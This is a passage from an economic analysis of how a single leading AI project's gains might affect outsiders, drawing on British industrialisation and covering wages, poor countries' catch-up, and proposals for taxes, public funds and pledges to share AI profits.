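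Indians who bought cloth gained from lower prices, and weavers could buy cheap British yarn. But a spinner who saved a few pence on a new garment and lost most of her income was much worse off. The model of Clark and colleagues can't show such losses, because it treats everyone in a region as one average consumer.

### How Britain used force

Britain won some of these markets partly through what Clark describes as an armed policy of free trade. It defeated China in 1842, took Hong Kong and made China let in British opium. It used a show of force to get trading rights in Persia in 1841 and intervened in Egypt the same year, partly because it disliked the ruler's protectionist policies. India, as a colony, also had to accept free trade.

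Britain had not always wanted free trade for itself. Parliament banned imports of printed Indian cottons in 1701 and extended the ban to most plain ones in 1721, and some restrictions lasted until 1774. Broadberry and Gupta doubt that these laws helped British cotton makers much, since merchants found ways around them. Tariffs seem to have mattered more later, but India wasn't free to use them to protect its industry. According to Clark, by 1850 the only countries that still had cotton-spinning industries were those, like the United States, that had protected them against British imports.

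Clark and colleagues argue that Britain's trading partners also gained when Britain forced them to trade, because they got cheaper manufactured goods. That may be true of their total consumption, but that measure leaves out the people killed in the wars, the harm done by opium and the loss of the power to set tariffs.

Valuable exports could also attract conquest. *An Economic Rationale for the African Scramble* (Frankema, Williamson and Woltjer, 2015) links the European seizure of Africa to a boom in African commodity prices between 1845 and 1885. Good terms of trade made African producers richer but also gave Europeans a reason to take control of the land.

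### Britain's share of the world economy

Britain had 1.8% of the world's people in 1850, but according to Clark it produced two-thirds of the world's coal and half of its iron and cotton textiles. The cotton figure may leave out much handmade cloth. In their 2008 model, Clark and colleagues assume that the rest of the world's cotton industry was nearly five times as large as Britain's, which would put Britain's share at about a sixth.

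Britain's share of total world output was much smaller. The model's data imply that it was about 4% in the 1850s. For the 1760s, the researchers assumed that the English were no richer than people elsewhere, so Britain's share of output would have matched its share of the world's population, roughly 1%. On these figures, British output grew about fourfold relative to everyone else's, half the eightfold rise that Davidson uses. The figures are rough, and a longer period would probably give a larger rise.

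The difference doesn't overturn Davidson's example, because a fourfold relative rise would take the United States from a quarter of world output to 57%. Any relative rise above threefold would give it a majority. Britain never came close to a majority because it started from such a small share.

Clark (2006), in *What made Britannia great?*, argues that Britain's industrial and military power grew mainly because its population did, not because of its technology. Most of the new methods helped its competitors as much as Britain. If that is right, a country can lead the world in technology without keeping much of an advantage, but it can pull ahead if its workforce grows faster than others'. The project's workers would be machines, and their number might double in a year or so, whereas Britain's population took most of a century to triple.

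### Many competing firms and a single project

The fall in prices is the part of Britain's experience that would apply least to a single AI project. Cotton firms couldn't keep their prices up because their competitors had the same machines, but a sole seller would pass on less of any saving. In the earlier example, where the project charges everyone the same price for AI, a €10 fall in its costs would lower the price by only €5. If it set a separate price for each customer, it might not lower prices at all.

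The East India Company, which long held a monopoly on British trade with India, is in some ways a closer parallel to the project than the cotton firms. Broadberry and Gupta think the Company was probably powerful enough in parts of India to hold down the prices it paid for cloth. Chilosi and Federico (2013), in *Asian Globalisations*, find that Asia's terms of trade improved substantially after 1800, and that the fall of Western trading monopolies was a major cause. This supports the view that outsiders' gains depend on how many buyers and sellers they can choose between, as well as on how good the leader's technology is.

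Britain also failed to keep its methods secret. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, but workers and machines left anyway. A project that ran its AI on its own computers would leak fewer secrets, though the manufacturers that built its first machines would still learn how to make them.

The evidence on dependence applies better to an AI project, at least for the early years. Britain came to need other countries more as it got further ahead, because it specialised in a few goods and its population outgrew its farmland. A project that concentrated on AI and bought everything else would be in the same position. Its machines would also need more sites, ore and energy as they multiplied, much as Britain's growing population needed more food. To become self-sufficient, the project would have to give up some of the gains from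 specialising and acquire enough land, neither of which Britain did at home.

A leader in that position can still be hard to bargain with. Britain could have replaced most of what it bought from North America, so North America alone had limited power over it. The rest of the world never acted together. The project could likewise press most of its suppliers for better terms by threatening to buy from their competitors, though it could not do this with ASML.

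Britain depended on other countries for markets and materials, but that didn't make it treat them well. It used its navy to secure access to both. The British case therefore gives little support to the assumption that the project would respect property and contracts, because Britain often respected them only when its trading partners were strong enough to insist.

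## What happens to incomes outside the project

Cheap British cloth benefited most of its foreign buyers but ruined many Indian spinners. A lead in AI might similarly help some outsiders and hurt others, although there is a simple argument that outsiders as a group need not become poorer. The evidence comes mostly from economic models, with some from the history of wages and the slow spread of older technologies.

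### Keeping the old economy

Before the project gets ahead, outsiders already have workers, farms, factories and the knowledge to run them. If nobody takes these away, outsiders can keep making the same things and selling them to one another. Their total income should therefore not fall below what it was before the project got ahead.

Restrepo formalizes this argument by imagining a zone without AI, but the zone protects wages only if land and energy aren't scarce. Restrepo also makes the weaker claim that even if they are scarce, wages and rents together would not fall, because when land becomes more expensive, the extra money goes to its owners. In this scenario, people outside the project own nearly all the land.

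In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) work out when new technology raises wages. In their simplest case, workers get whatever is left of output after paying for materials and capital. Suppose a country makes goods worth 100 a year and uses up 20 in materials. Its machines are worth 200 and cost 30 a year (5% of their value in interest and 10% in wear). Workers get the remaining 50. If a new technology raises output to 110 with the same inputs, workers get 60.

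With many kinds of goods and workers, average wages still rise as long as machines don't get more expensive relative to consumer goods. Caselli and Manning name three things that could prevent this: a scarce resource whose owners capture the gains, weaker competition that lets sellers raise their prices, and higher interest rates. The project could cause all three. It would also probably make machines more expensive at first by buying so many of them. The result compares economies that have finished adjusting, so we can infer little from it about those early years.

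### Who could fall through the floor

Tenants are the most obvious losers. A family that earns €3,000 a month might spend €1,500 on rent, food and energy. If the project's demand for land and power doubled those prices, the family would have nothing left, even though its wage hadn't changed. Its landlord would be richer, so the total income of outsiders might not have fallen.

Higher interest rates would have a similar effect. If the project offered lenders a high return, other borrowers would have to match it. In the country above, an increase in the interest rate from 5% to 10% would raise the cost of the same machines from 30 to 40. With the old technology, wages would fall from 50 to 40. Local savers would receive the difference if they owned the machines, but a country that had borrowed from abroad would lose it.

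A country can also lose its customers to the project. Suppose one country sells Germany 10 million shirts a year at €5 each and spends the €50 million on 500 German machines. The project then offers Germany shirts at €2. If the exporter matches that price, it can afford only 200 machines. Germany saves the €30 million that the exporter loses, so countries outside the project are no poorer as a group. But the exporter can't go back to its old economy by itself, because that economy depended on Germany buying its shirts.

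The project's pollution could make outsiders poorer even if they never traded with it. Binder warned that burning enough coal to power a fast industrial expansion would be disastrous for the climate. Farmers could keep their land and still have smaller harvests because rainfall changed. To get compensation, they would need a court with power over the project.

Governments might lose revenue just as more people needed help. When an accountancy firm employs 50 people, the state taxes their wages. If the firm's clients switch to the project's AI, their fees go abroad, and the state has to support 50 unemployed accountants with less tax revenue. It could tax the fees, but that would make the AI more expensive for local firms.

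All of this assumes the project leaves outsiders' property alone. Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital* that groups with a lot of wealth and little power have often had it taken. Outsiders would be such a group if they still owned most of the world's capital after the project stopped needing them. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on property law against a superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon and waving it at the sea.

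So the argument puts a lower limit on outsiders' combined income as long as the climate and the law remain stable, but any particular tenant, exporter or accountant could still lose income.

### When machines raise wages

Machines have usually raised wages because they needed people to run them. Suppose a town has 100 workers and 80 diggers. A digger with a driver does €300 of work a day, and a worker with a shovel does €30. Since 20 workers have no digger, the owners can hire drivers for little more than €30. If the town gets another 40 diggers, 20 have no driver, so the owners compete for workers and wages rise towards €300.

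If robots can drive the diggers for €50 a day each, nobody will pay a person more than €50 for the same work, however many robots the town has. If the town employs 100 people and 900 robots at that rate, people receive 10% of the total pay. With 9,900 robots they receive 1%, although each person still earns €50 a day.

Economists call the diggers complements to labour and the robots substitutes. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel argue that capital has mostly been a complement until now. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which strongly supports this for the United States. In rich countries, owners of capital have received between 20% and 40% of income, and workers the rest. They expect capital's share to approach 100% once machines can do everything. The essay is about inequality, and they note that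 wages could still be very high.

Pay has risen before while labour's share of income fell. *Resolving the automation paradox*, a working paper from January 2026, attributes 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share. Its estimates also imply that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in the United States and eleven other industrial countries, so more automation should raise pay there. However, those machines still needed people, so the finding may not carry over to machines that don't.

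The effect on incomes also depends on how much cheaper AI is than the workers it replaces. If AI does a €50,000 job for €49,000, the worker loses their salary and everyone else saves only €1,000. If it does the job for €1,000, everyone else saves €49,000, which they can spend on other things, including other people's work. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) similarly argues that automation could be good for workers only if it vastly outperforms them.

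In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell argued that the bad case is unlikely to last, because AI good enough to replace a great many workers would probably also make the economy grow fast. But a sole seller could recreate the bad case by charging €49,000 for AI that costs €1,000 to run.

Pay could also fall abruptly. In Restrepo's model, when computing power limits automation, machines take over jobs gradually and total wages rise throughout. When know-how is the limit, machines take over a job as soon as someone works out how to automate it, and pay for that work can drop suddenly. A project that released decades of progress all at once would probably cause abrupt change of this kind.

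### Whether workers' share would fall to nothing

Albrecht (2026, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*) accepts that capital's share could rise to 70% or 80% but doubts that it would reach 100%. For that to happen, people would have to have no comparative advantage in anything, or machines would have to keep multiplying without limit. Investors will keep adding machines only while each new one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, a new machine has to earn 33% of its price a year, however many machines already exist.

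Mowshowitz objects that Albrecht asks how easily machines can replace workers in a scenario that assumes they already have. Binder's figures also suggest that machines would meet Albrecht's condition at first. Binder's automated economy could grow by 59% a year after replacing worn-out equipment. Subtracting another 25 percentage points for equipment becoming outdated would leave 34%, far more than the return savers usually ask for.

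That would be hard to keep up forever, because land and good ore would run short. So Albrecht is probably right that machine owners wouldn't receive all income, but the rest might go to landowners instead of workers. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income today, and expect that share to stay low for a long time. They think it would rise towards 100% if robot factories and solar panels eventually filled the planet. People outside the project who had kept their land until then could do very well.

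The technology analyst Ben Thompson is more optimistic. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he argues that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, so it may not matter who owns the robots. This works only if the owners sell to everyone or give things away. Responding to similar optimism about markets, Mowshowitz writes that someone with no income and no capital starves even when prices are low.

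Ben Thompson also finds it odd to imagine such powerful AI under the property laws of 2025, and expects abundance to change how people think about ownership. That change could help outsiders if the project had to share, but they could equally lose their claim to the land and factories their fallback depends on.

He also argues that people will find new work, as they did when farming's share of American workers fell from 81% in 1810 to about 1% two centuries later. He expects much of that work to be valuable because a person does it. In Patel's interview, the economist Alex Imas described an experiment that gives this some support. Buyers offered much more for a one-off art print by a person than for one by AI. When the print was one of 500, their offers for the human print fell sharply, while their offers for the AI print stayed the same.

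Trammell doubts that such work will dominate spending. He suggests that a Mongolian economist of the distant past might have predicted that people with enough horses, yurts and yogurt would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many more things to buy.

However much outsiders valued such work, it would pay for imported medicines or robots only if the project's owners wanted it too.

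### How poor countries could lose their route to catching up

Poor countries have an abundance of low-wage workers, which rich countries lack. A garment factory in Ethiopia can undercut a German one because its wages are much lower. It can spend the profits on better sewing machines, which make the same workers more productive. Trammell and Patel think this is why the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest over about the past 75 years.

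If a robot can sew a shirt for less than an Ethiopian worker is paid to sew it, Ethiopian factories lose the advantage of low wages. Imported machines would still raise output, but they would work equally well anywhere, so a country's income would depend on how many machines it could afford. Suppose one country has $5,000 of capital per person and another has $100,000, and both double it every year. Both get rich quickly, but the second still has 20 times as much capital per person as the first.

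Countries with valuable minerals might do better. But natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Even if every mine and oil well belonged to the poorest countries, the income would replace only a small part of the wages their people might lose.

### A ten-year delay

*The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AGI*, a 2026 post on the blog ChatGDP, estimates what it would cost poor countries to automate later than rich ones. The author, who makes grants to help poor countries grow, starts with an equation for output:

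*Y* = (*K*/*f*)^*f* × (*L*/(1 − *f*))^(1 − *f*)

Here *K* is the amount of machinery, *L* is the number of workers and *f* is the share of tasks that machines do. As *f* rises, adding machines raises output more and the shortage of workers matters less, so the economy can grow faster. In the central case, rich countries automate all their tasks over 15 years, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Their growth rises to 18% a year. Poor countries follow the same path ten years later.

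The delay comes mostly from costs. If a robot costs $50,000 a year and replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000, the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker earns $2,000, the same robot would cost the employer $48,000 more than the worker. Poor countries also pay higher interest on loans and have less reliable electricity and fewer experienced managers. The model doesn't include the larger share of their output that comes from farming and mining, which AI would probably automate later than office work.

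As machines get cheaper, they eventually become worth using in Lilongwe too. If they have to cost a tenth as much to compete with workers there as they do in rich countries, their cost has to halve about 3.3 more times after they become worth using in rich countries. If it halves every three years, the delay is about ten years.

Some historical evidence supports a delay of that length. The post cites a study of 25 technologies in 139 countries, which found that the internet reached poor countries about six years after rich ones, and mobile phones and personal computers six to eight years after. New technologies have been arriving sooner, but the gap in how intensively countries use them has widened. Smartphones, which are much cheaper than automated factories, took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

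After 25 years, poor countries have about a fifth of the income they would have had without the delay, though they are still richer than they were at the start. By then, a country that started on time has had 15 years of automation and ten years of growth at full speed, while a country that started late has only just finished automating. If ordinary growth is about 2% a year, the late country has missed ten years of an extra 16 percentage points of growth, which leaves it with *e*^(−1.6), or about 20%, of the income it would have had if it had started on time.

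Each year taken off the delay is worth an estimated $42.6 trillion, with future income discounted at 4% a year. That is more than a third of the world's annual output. Shared among the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, it comes to about $7,900 each, nearly twice their average income of $4,200 a year.

### Objections to the estimate

Many economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to growth. The author accepts that the post is just a thought experiment if they are right, but thinks that people who expected rapid progress in AI have had the better record over the past five years. The 18% figure is also far above the roughly 5% that AI experts forecast for 2050 in the survey's rapid scenario. The author replies that the forecasters allowed for regulation and other obstacles, while the model assumes that machines do everything.

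That assumption includes physical work, and the estimate depends heavily on it. If robots stayed clumsy, poor countries could specialise in making things by hand and sell them to countries made rich by AI. The author concedes that the main argument would then matter much less.

Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, thought the model was too optimistic about poor countries, because many never finished adopting earlier technologies. Output per person in Britain was about five times as high as in Mali in 1800, and is now about 25 times as high. The author agrees that a fixed delay is probably too optimistic, but left out permanent differences to keep the model simple.

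AI might instead spread faster than older technologies. A Nigerian chemical plant that can't find enough engineers could get advice from an AI. Imas similarly points out that mobile banking is more common in Nigeria than in Germany. The author hopes for something like this but doubts it would overcome the cost of machines and the low wages that make buying them unprofitable.

Growth in rich countries could also raise demand for poor countries' exports, though probably mainly for tourism and for the minerals and fuel that automated industry needs. Strict regulation might slow the rich countries down, but competition between them makes that unlikely, and middle-income countries would be better placed than the poorest to take advantage of a slowdown.

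In the model, people outside the project would not catch up quickly, because growth comes from machines that someone has to buy and not from ideas that anyone can copy for free. Even if the gap did close later, billions of people would have spent years with much lower incomes than they could have had. Both points are replies to the objection that everyone will soon be so rich that a short delay won't matter.

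### If the project set the delay

In the ChatGDP model the delay depends on costs and wages, but a sole project could choose it, and every outsider would be behind, including Germany. The next table extends the model's central case to other delays, again with ordinary growth at 2%, and shows the delayed country's income after both countries have finished automating.

| Delay | Income compared with no delay |
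|---|---|
| 1 year | 85% |
| 2 years | 73% |
| 5 years | 45% |
| 10 years | 20% |
| 20 years | 4% |
| 30 years | 0.8% |

The project could lengthen the delay by charging more. If it sold machines at four times what they cost to make, that cost would have to halve two more times before outsiders found the machines worth buying. If each halving took three years, Germany would be six years behind the project and Malawi sixteen. If the project refused to sell, the delay would last until outsiders invented or copied the machines.

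The project could also choose a different delay for each country, selling to allies and refusing everyone else. A government could make that choice for it, as the US government briefly did for Anthropic in June 2026.

A project that wanted the most revenue might supply poor countries sooner. If a robot cost it $500 a year to provide, it could charge $60,000 a year in Seattle and $1,500 in Lilongwe, as long as nobody could ship the cheap robots to Seattle. An employer in Lilongwe who replaced a worker earning $2,000 a year with a robot would save $500 a year. But if the worker found no other job, the worker and employer together would be $1,500 a year worse off, while the project made a profit of $1,000.

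The $42.6 trillion estimate has a gap when applied to a single project, because the model counts a country's output without accounting for who receives it. Local people receive that output only if they own the machines or can tax them.

Imas illustrates a similar uncertainty by comparing electricity with social media. Both spread widely, but users got most of the benefit from electricity, while social media platforms kept much of the benefit from their services. Electricity suppliers are often monopolies, so a single seller doesn't necessarily keep all the benefit. But governments usually regulate what those suppliers charge, and the project might be much harder to regulate.

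### A small share of a rich world

Outsiders' share of world income can collapse without making them poorer. Suppose outsiders produce 100 a year, of which workers get 60, and the project's industry grows from nothing to 900. The workers' share of world income falls from 60% to 6%, even though no one's pay has fallen.

Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a single economy. Suppose growth without AI would be 2% a year and workers would get 60% of income. If AI raised growth to 10%, workers would earn as much in total after ten years as they would have without AI, even if their share had fallen to 28%. At 5% growth, their share could fall only to 45%. If it fell further, the government could make up the difference by taxing the larger economy. But most of the growth might be inside the project, where outsiders' governments couldn't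 tax it.

Cheaper goods could raise living standards even if wages stayed the same. Suppose a household spends €500 a month on medicines and manufactured goods and €1,500 on rent, food and care. The project cuts the price of the medicines and goods by 90%, but its demand for land and energy raises the other prices by 20%. The household now pays €1,850 for what used to cost €2,000. If the other prices rose by more than 30%, the household would be worse off.

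The gain would be larger than this if the project sold things that nobody can buy today, such as a cure for dementia. Small savings would also go further. If the price of solar panels halved three times, savings that now buy one panel would buy eight. But as ChatGDP notes, people with very low incomes might not be able to afford even cheap new goods, so growth in poor countries would still matter.

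People disagree about whether the remaining gap would matter. Patel thinks extreme inequality would be hard to justify even if everyone were rich. Ben Thompson thinks people judge their lives largely by comparison with others, so social media can make them feel poor even when they have plenty. Mowshowitz would happily accept other people owning galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth, didn't age, and the political system was stable, but he worries that great wealth turns into power.

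Relative income also directly affects what people can buy. A patient who gets a cheap cure is better off even if their share of world income has fallen by 90%. But they could still lose their home if the project outbid them for the land.

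## Who owns the project's gains and what could make it share them

The project's gains would belong to its owners, who might be millions of shareholders, a government, or a handful of people whom nobody can remove. Outsiders' chances of getting a share differ in each case. The evidence comes from published proposals, arithmetic and today's AI companies' own documents, since nobody has yet had to keep a promise to give away wealth on this scale.

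### Where $100 of profit would go

Suppose the project is an American company with $100 left after paying its suppliers and staff. It owes lenders $5 in interest. The federal government takes 21% of the other $95 in tax, about $20, and the remaining $75 belongs to the shareholders.

The shareholders might not receive any of it, because the board decides whether to pay it out, and a project that wanted to grow quickly would spend it on factories. The government might not get its $20 either. US tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment at once, so a project that spent the whole $95 on machines could owe no tax that year.

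In a state programme the $100 goes to the treasury, unless a contractor owns the AI and keeps a share. Citizens gain if the government spends the money on them or lowers their taxes, and foreigners have no claim to it. A legislature can usually control such a programme by threatening not to fund it, but this stops working once the programme earns enough to cover its own costs.

If a small group seized control, it would decide where the money went, but it would have to keep paying the engineers and guards who could turn against it, at least until machines replaced them. Shareholders might still hold valid shares, but no court could make the group honour them.

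| Claimant | What it could claim | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Whatever is left after everyone else | A board that pays out, and courts that protect small owners |
| Staff | Wages, and shares they already hold | The project still needing them, and courts |
| Lenders | Fixed interest and repayment | Courts that enforce debts |
| Home government | Taxes, or the whole project if it nationalises it | Power over the project's owners and computers |
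| Host governments | Taxes on land, factories and sales | The project still wanting to operate or sell there |

Lenders are paid before shareholders, but the amount they are owed doesn't grow with the project's profits. A bank that lent $1 billion at 8% would receive $80 million a year in interest even if those profits rose a thousandfold.

### Who owns the leading laboratories

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The table combines figures from the company's final prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), with an estimate of the founders' stake based on the value of the shares they have pledged to charity.

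| Holder | Claim on profits | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | No general vote |
| Google | 13.4% | No general vote |
| Seven co-founders | roughly 9% | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of seven directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects the other four directors |
| Everyone else | over 60% | Up to 49.9% of the general vote |

If Anthropic were the project and paid out the $75, Amazon would get about $11, Google $10 and the founders $7. But Amazon and Google couldn't force the payout by voting. The founders control the general vote through a single share, and neither that share nor the trust's shares carry any right to profits.

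Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested. It also says the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and the "long-term benefit of humanity". The duty extends to outsiders, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over it.

The power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has grown. In 2023 it could elect one of five directors and would later be able to elect a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). But Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can still overrule it.

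At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation controls the company and owns part of it. After a reorganisation in October 2025, the foundation held 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and staff, former staff and other investors 47%, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI was worth $852 billion when it later filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Selling shares to new investors will reduce those percentages.

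Some outsiders have already bought shares in a leading AI company. Seven technology companies, most of which are Anthropic's suppliers, bought $26 billion of its non-voting shares alongside the public sale. They included Nvidia, Broadcom and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Singapore's state investor, GIC (2026), invested before Anthropic was listed. A project that never listed its shares would leave nearly everyone unable to buy them. Trammell and Patel note that the sultan of Oman can invest directly in a private AI company, while an American saving for retirement can't.

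### Four ways to share

Other people could get part of the gains through taxes, shares, advance pledges or direct gifts of technology.

| Method | Who receives | When it pays | Trigger | How the project could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on profits | The taxing country | Each profitable year | Reported profit | Reinvest everything, or report the profit elsewhere |
| Tax on capital | The taxing country, or every country if the tax is global | Every year | Owning machines and other assets | Build in a tax haven, at sea or in space |
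| Public shareholding | Whomever the fund serves | When the company pays dividends or the fund sells | A decision by the board or the fund | Pay no dividends, or issue cheap new shares to insiders |
| Advance pledge | Recipients the distributor chooses | After profits become enormous | Profits above a set level | Keep profits off the books, or refuse to pay |
| Technology or computing power | Whoever gets access | At once | The project's decision, or a contract | Supply an old version, or cut off access |

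### Taxing the project

Both leading laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI, accept that taxes may have to rise. Jackson and Kanik quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2025 that the response to AI would involve "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies". They also cite OpenAI's suggestion of higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income and lasting profits from AI. In June 2026 Amodei proposed paying for a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains, according to Fortune (2026). These suggestions to lawmakers don't bind either company.

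A profit tax would miss much of what the project gained. When its robots build more robots for its own use, there is no sale and so no profit to tax. Its industry could grow a thousandfold while it reported only modest profits from selling films and drugs.

A yearly tax on capital would apply to those robots. Trammell and Patel think that once machines do all the work, a global tax on capital with higher rates for larger fortunes will be essentially the only way to stop inequality becoming extreme, unless the rich become unusually generous. They admit it would slow growth more than such taxes do today, because growth would depend on how much people reinvested.

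Capital can also leave a country that taxes it. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its taxes. The investor then puts all new money into the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one in around a decade. At 100%, this takes less than a year. Robot factories don't need a skilled local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere.

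Today other countries can punish a tax haven at little cost to themselves, because its economy is small. But a haven that attracted the project's factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel have some hope, which they call tenuous, that AI could catch cheats quickly and make threats of punishment believable.

Owners can't move land to avoid a tax, but a tax on natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn, about 5% of world income.

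Host countries would have to deal with the project using creative accounting to shift profits abroad. Suppose the project buys the German factory from the first section, which earns €100 million a year before paying for AI. The factory pays the project's American head office €90 million for the AI and reports a profit of €10 million. At a tax rate of 30%, Germany collects €3 million instead of €30 million.

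Germany could tax the payment for AI instead. This wouldn't raise the price for local firms if the project already charged each firm the most that firm would pay. If an independent factory was paying the full €90 million and Germany took €40 million of it, the project would keep €50 million, still far more than the AI costs it to supply. The project's best response would be to stop selling in Germany and supply Polish factories instead, so Germany would want Poland to have the same tax.

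### Shares held for the public

*Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* (Chao, 2026) describes proposals for an "AI dividend" modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil and gas royalties and pays residents from the returns. Alaska could insist on royalties because the oil was in Alaska, but a government would have less leverage over an AI company that could move elsewhere.

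A national fund could also own part of the project. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US sovereign wealth fund on 1 June 2026, and it connects the idea with growing public discontent over AI. So far, governments have done much less than the companies to share the gains, at least on paper.

The choice between a tax and a stake depends on how soon people need the money. Suppose the project has $1 trillion of machines, whose value would double every year if it reinvested everything. A 10% tax on each year's gain would raise $100 billion in the first year and $68 trillion over ten years, but would slow the project's growth. A 10% stake that pays no dividends would be worth $102 trillion after those ten years. Someone who loses their job in the second year would be better off with the tax.

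Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a Public Benefit Fund, which might give to charities or pay particular groups of people directly. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If each rise is measured from the previous one, a thousandfold increase in value would include 17 of them and could bring the fund's stake to 39%.

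But the board can skip any of those steps. Anthropic owns the whole fund, so outsiders own none of it until the fund gives something away. The stake was worth about $74 billion on 23 November, but Anthropic had announced no timetable for spending it, as Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

OpenAI's foundation is a separate body, so the company would have a harder time taking back the foundation's stake. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) valued the stake at about $130 billion and said the foundation would get more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone. The foundation plans to spend an initial $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks.

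Even a well-meaning foundation could put off giving for a very long time. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, which today is roughly enough to keep them from growing without limit. If its assets doubled every year, a foundation could spend the required 5% and still end each year almost twice as rich.

### Pledges made before the profits arrive

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed the best-known advance pledge. A company would sign a contract, long before it had any prospect of extraordinary profits, to donate part of them. It would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. The table applies these rates to today's world output of about $120 trillion.

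| Yearly profit | Amount owed | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | nothing | 0% |
| $1.2 trillion | $11 billion | 0.9% |
| $12 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 18% |
| $60 trillion | $26 trillion | 44% |

At its present size, Anthropic would owe nothing even if all its revenue were profit.

Directors have to act in their company's interests, but O'Keefe and colleagues think American courts would still let them give away trillions, because courts judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. In 2005, when Facebook was worth about $100 million, it gave Mark Zuckerberg share options that eventually brought him more than $5 billion. The options were a reasonable reward at the time.

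Unlike a tax, the clause needs only the consent of individual companies, and the money can cross borders. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents it as a middle way, in case ordinary taxes can't handle one laboratory's enormous profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, and that a company might evade the clause through loopholes or clever accounting. Neither the clause nor a profit tax would cover machines that the project built for itself.

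They also leave open who should distribute the money. One candidate is the Windfall Trust, which aims to build a safety net for everyone in the world, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI's Role in Reshaping Power Distribution*.

Anthropic's pledges are less binding than the clause. Its founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but the company's filing describes the promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. About half the staff take part in a donation scheme, in which the company adds one or three shares for each share they pledge. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the pledges, matching shares and fund together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit. Much of this may take years to reach anyone, because some will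 sit in donor-advised funds, which don't have to pay out on any schedule.

### Giving technology instead of money

The project could also share the technology itself. *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing* (Jang) lists ways to do this, such as pooling computing power and data or widening access to the best AI. Chao suggests more public money for programs like the US National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power.

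Some gifts would cost the project almost nothing. If it has already found a drug that cures dementia, publishing the recipe would cost it only the sales it would have made, and a rival would learn little about AI from it. Poor countries might gain more from the recipe than from a small cash payment, since a factory could keep making the drug indefinitely. A gift of computing time is less secure, because the project can withdraw it. A robot that works without the project's AI is somewhere in between, because it stays useful only until it wears out.

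Jang prefers to let prices fall. If output grows by 6% a year and the central bank lets total spending grow by only 4%, prices drop by about 2% and everyone's money buys more. Something similar happened between 1873 and 1896, when American prices fell by nearly 30% while output and real wages rose. But Jang concedes that this policy would do little good if a monopolist set prices, and that it would help people with no income very little.

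### One per cent of a thousandfold economy

If the project's economy became 1,000 times as large as today's world economy, 1% of it would be ten times today's world output. That would be about $150,000 a year for each of the world's eight billion people, compared with an average of $15,000 now. The owners would keep the other 99%, and it's hard to think of anything they could do with the full amount that they couldn't do with that.

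The sum would be much smaller early on. When the project produces $1 trillion a year, 1% is $10 billion, or $1.25 per person. If output doubled every year, it would take about seven years to match today's world economy and another ten to become 1,000 times as large. The people who lose their jobs first would need help long before a 1% share could provide it.

A low cost doesn't give anyone a reason to pay, which was Yudkowsky's point about the rich man and the $77. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, around 2% of the country's output, so voluntary giving of 1% is plausible. But most of that money stayed in the United States, and the project's owners might also give mainly to people and causes close to them.

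Generous owners would also grow poorer relative to stingy ones. Trammell and Patel argue that in an automated economy nearly everything eventually belongs to those who save the most. If two owners start equally rich and earn the same return, and one gives away 1% of their wealth each year, the giver will have 37% as much as the other after a century. A project's many heirs could therefore give away a smaller share of their combined wealth over time, even if none of them changed their mind about giving.

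### Why an early promise is hard to enforce

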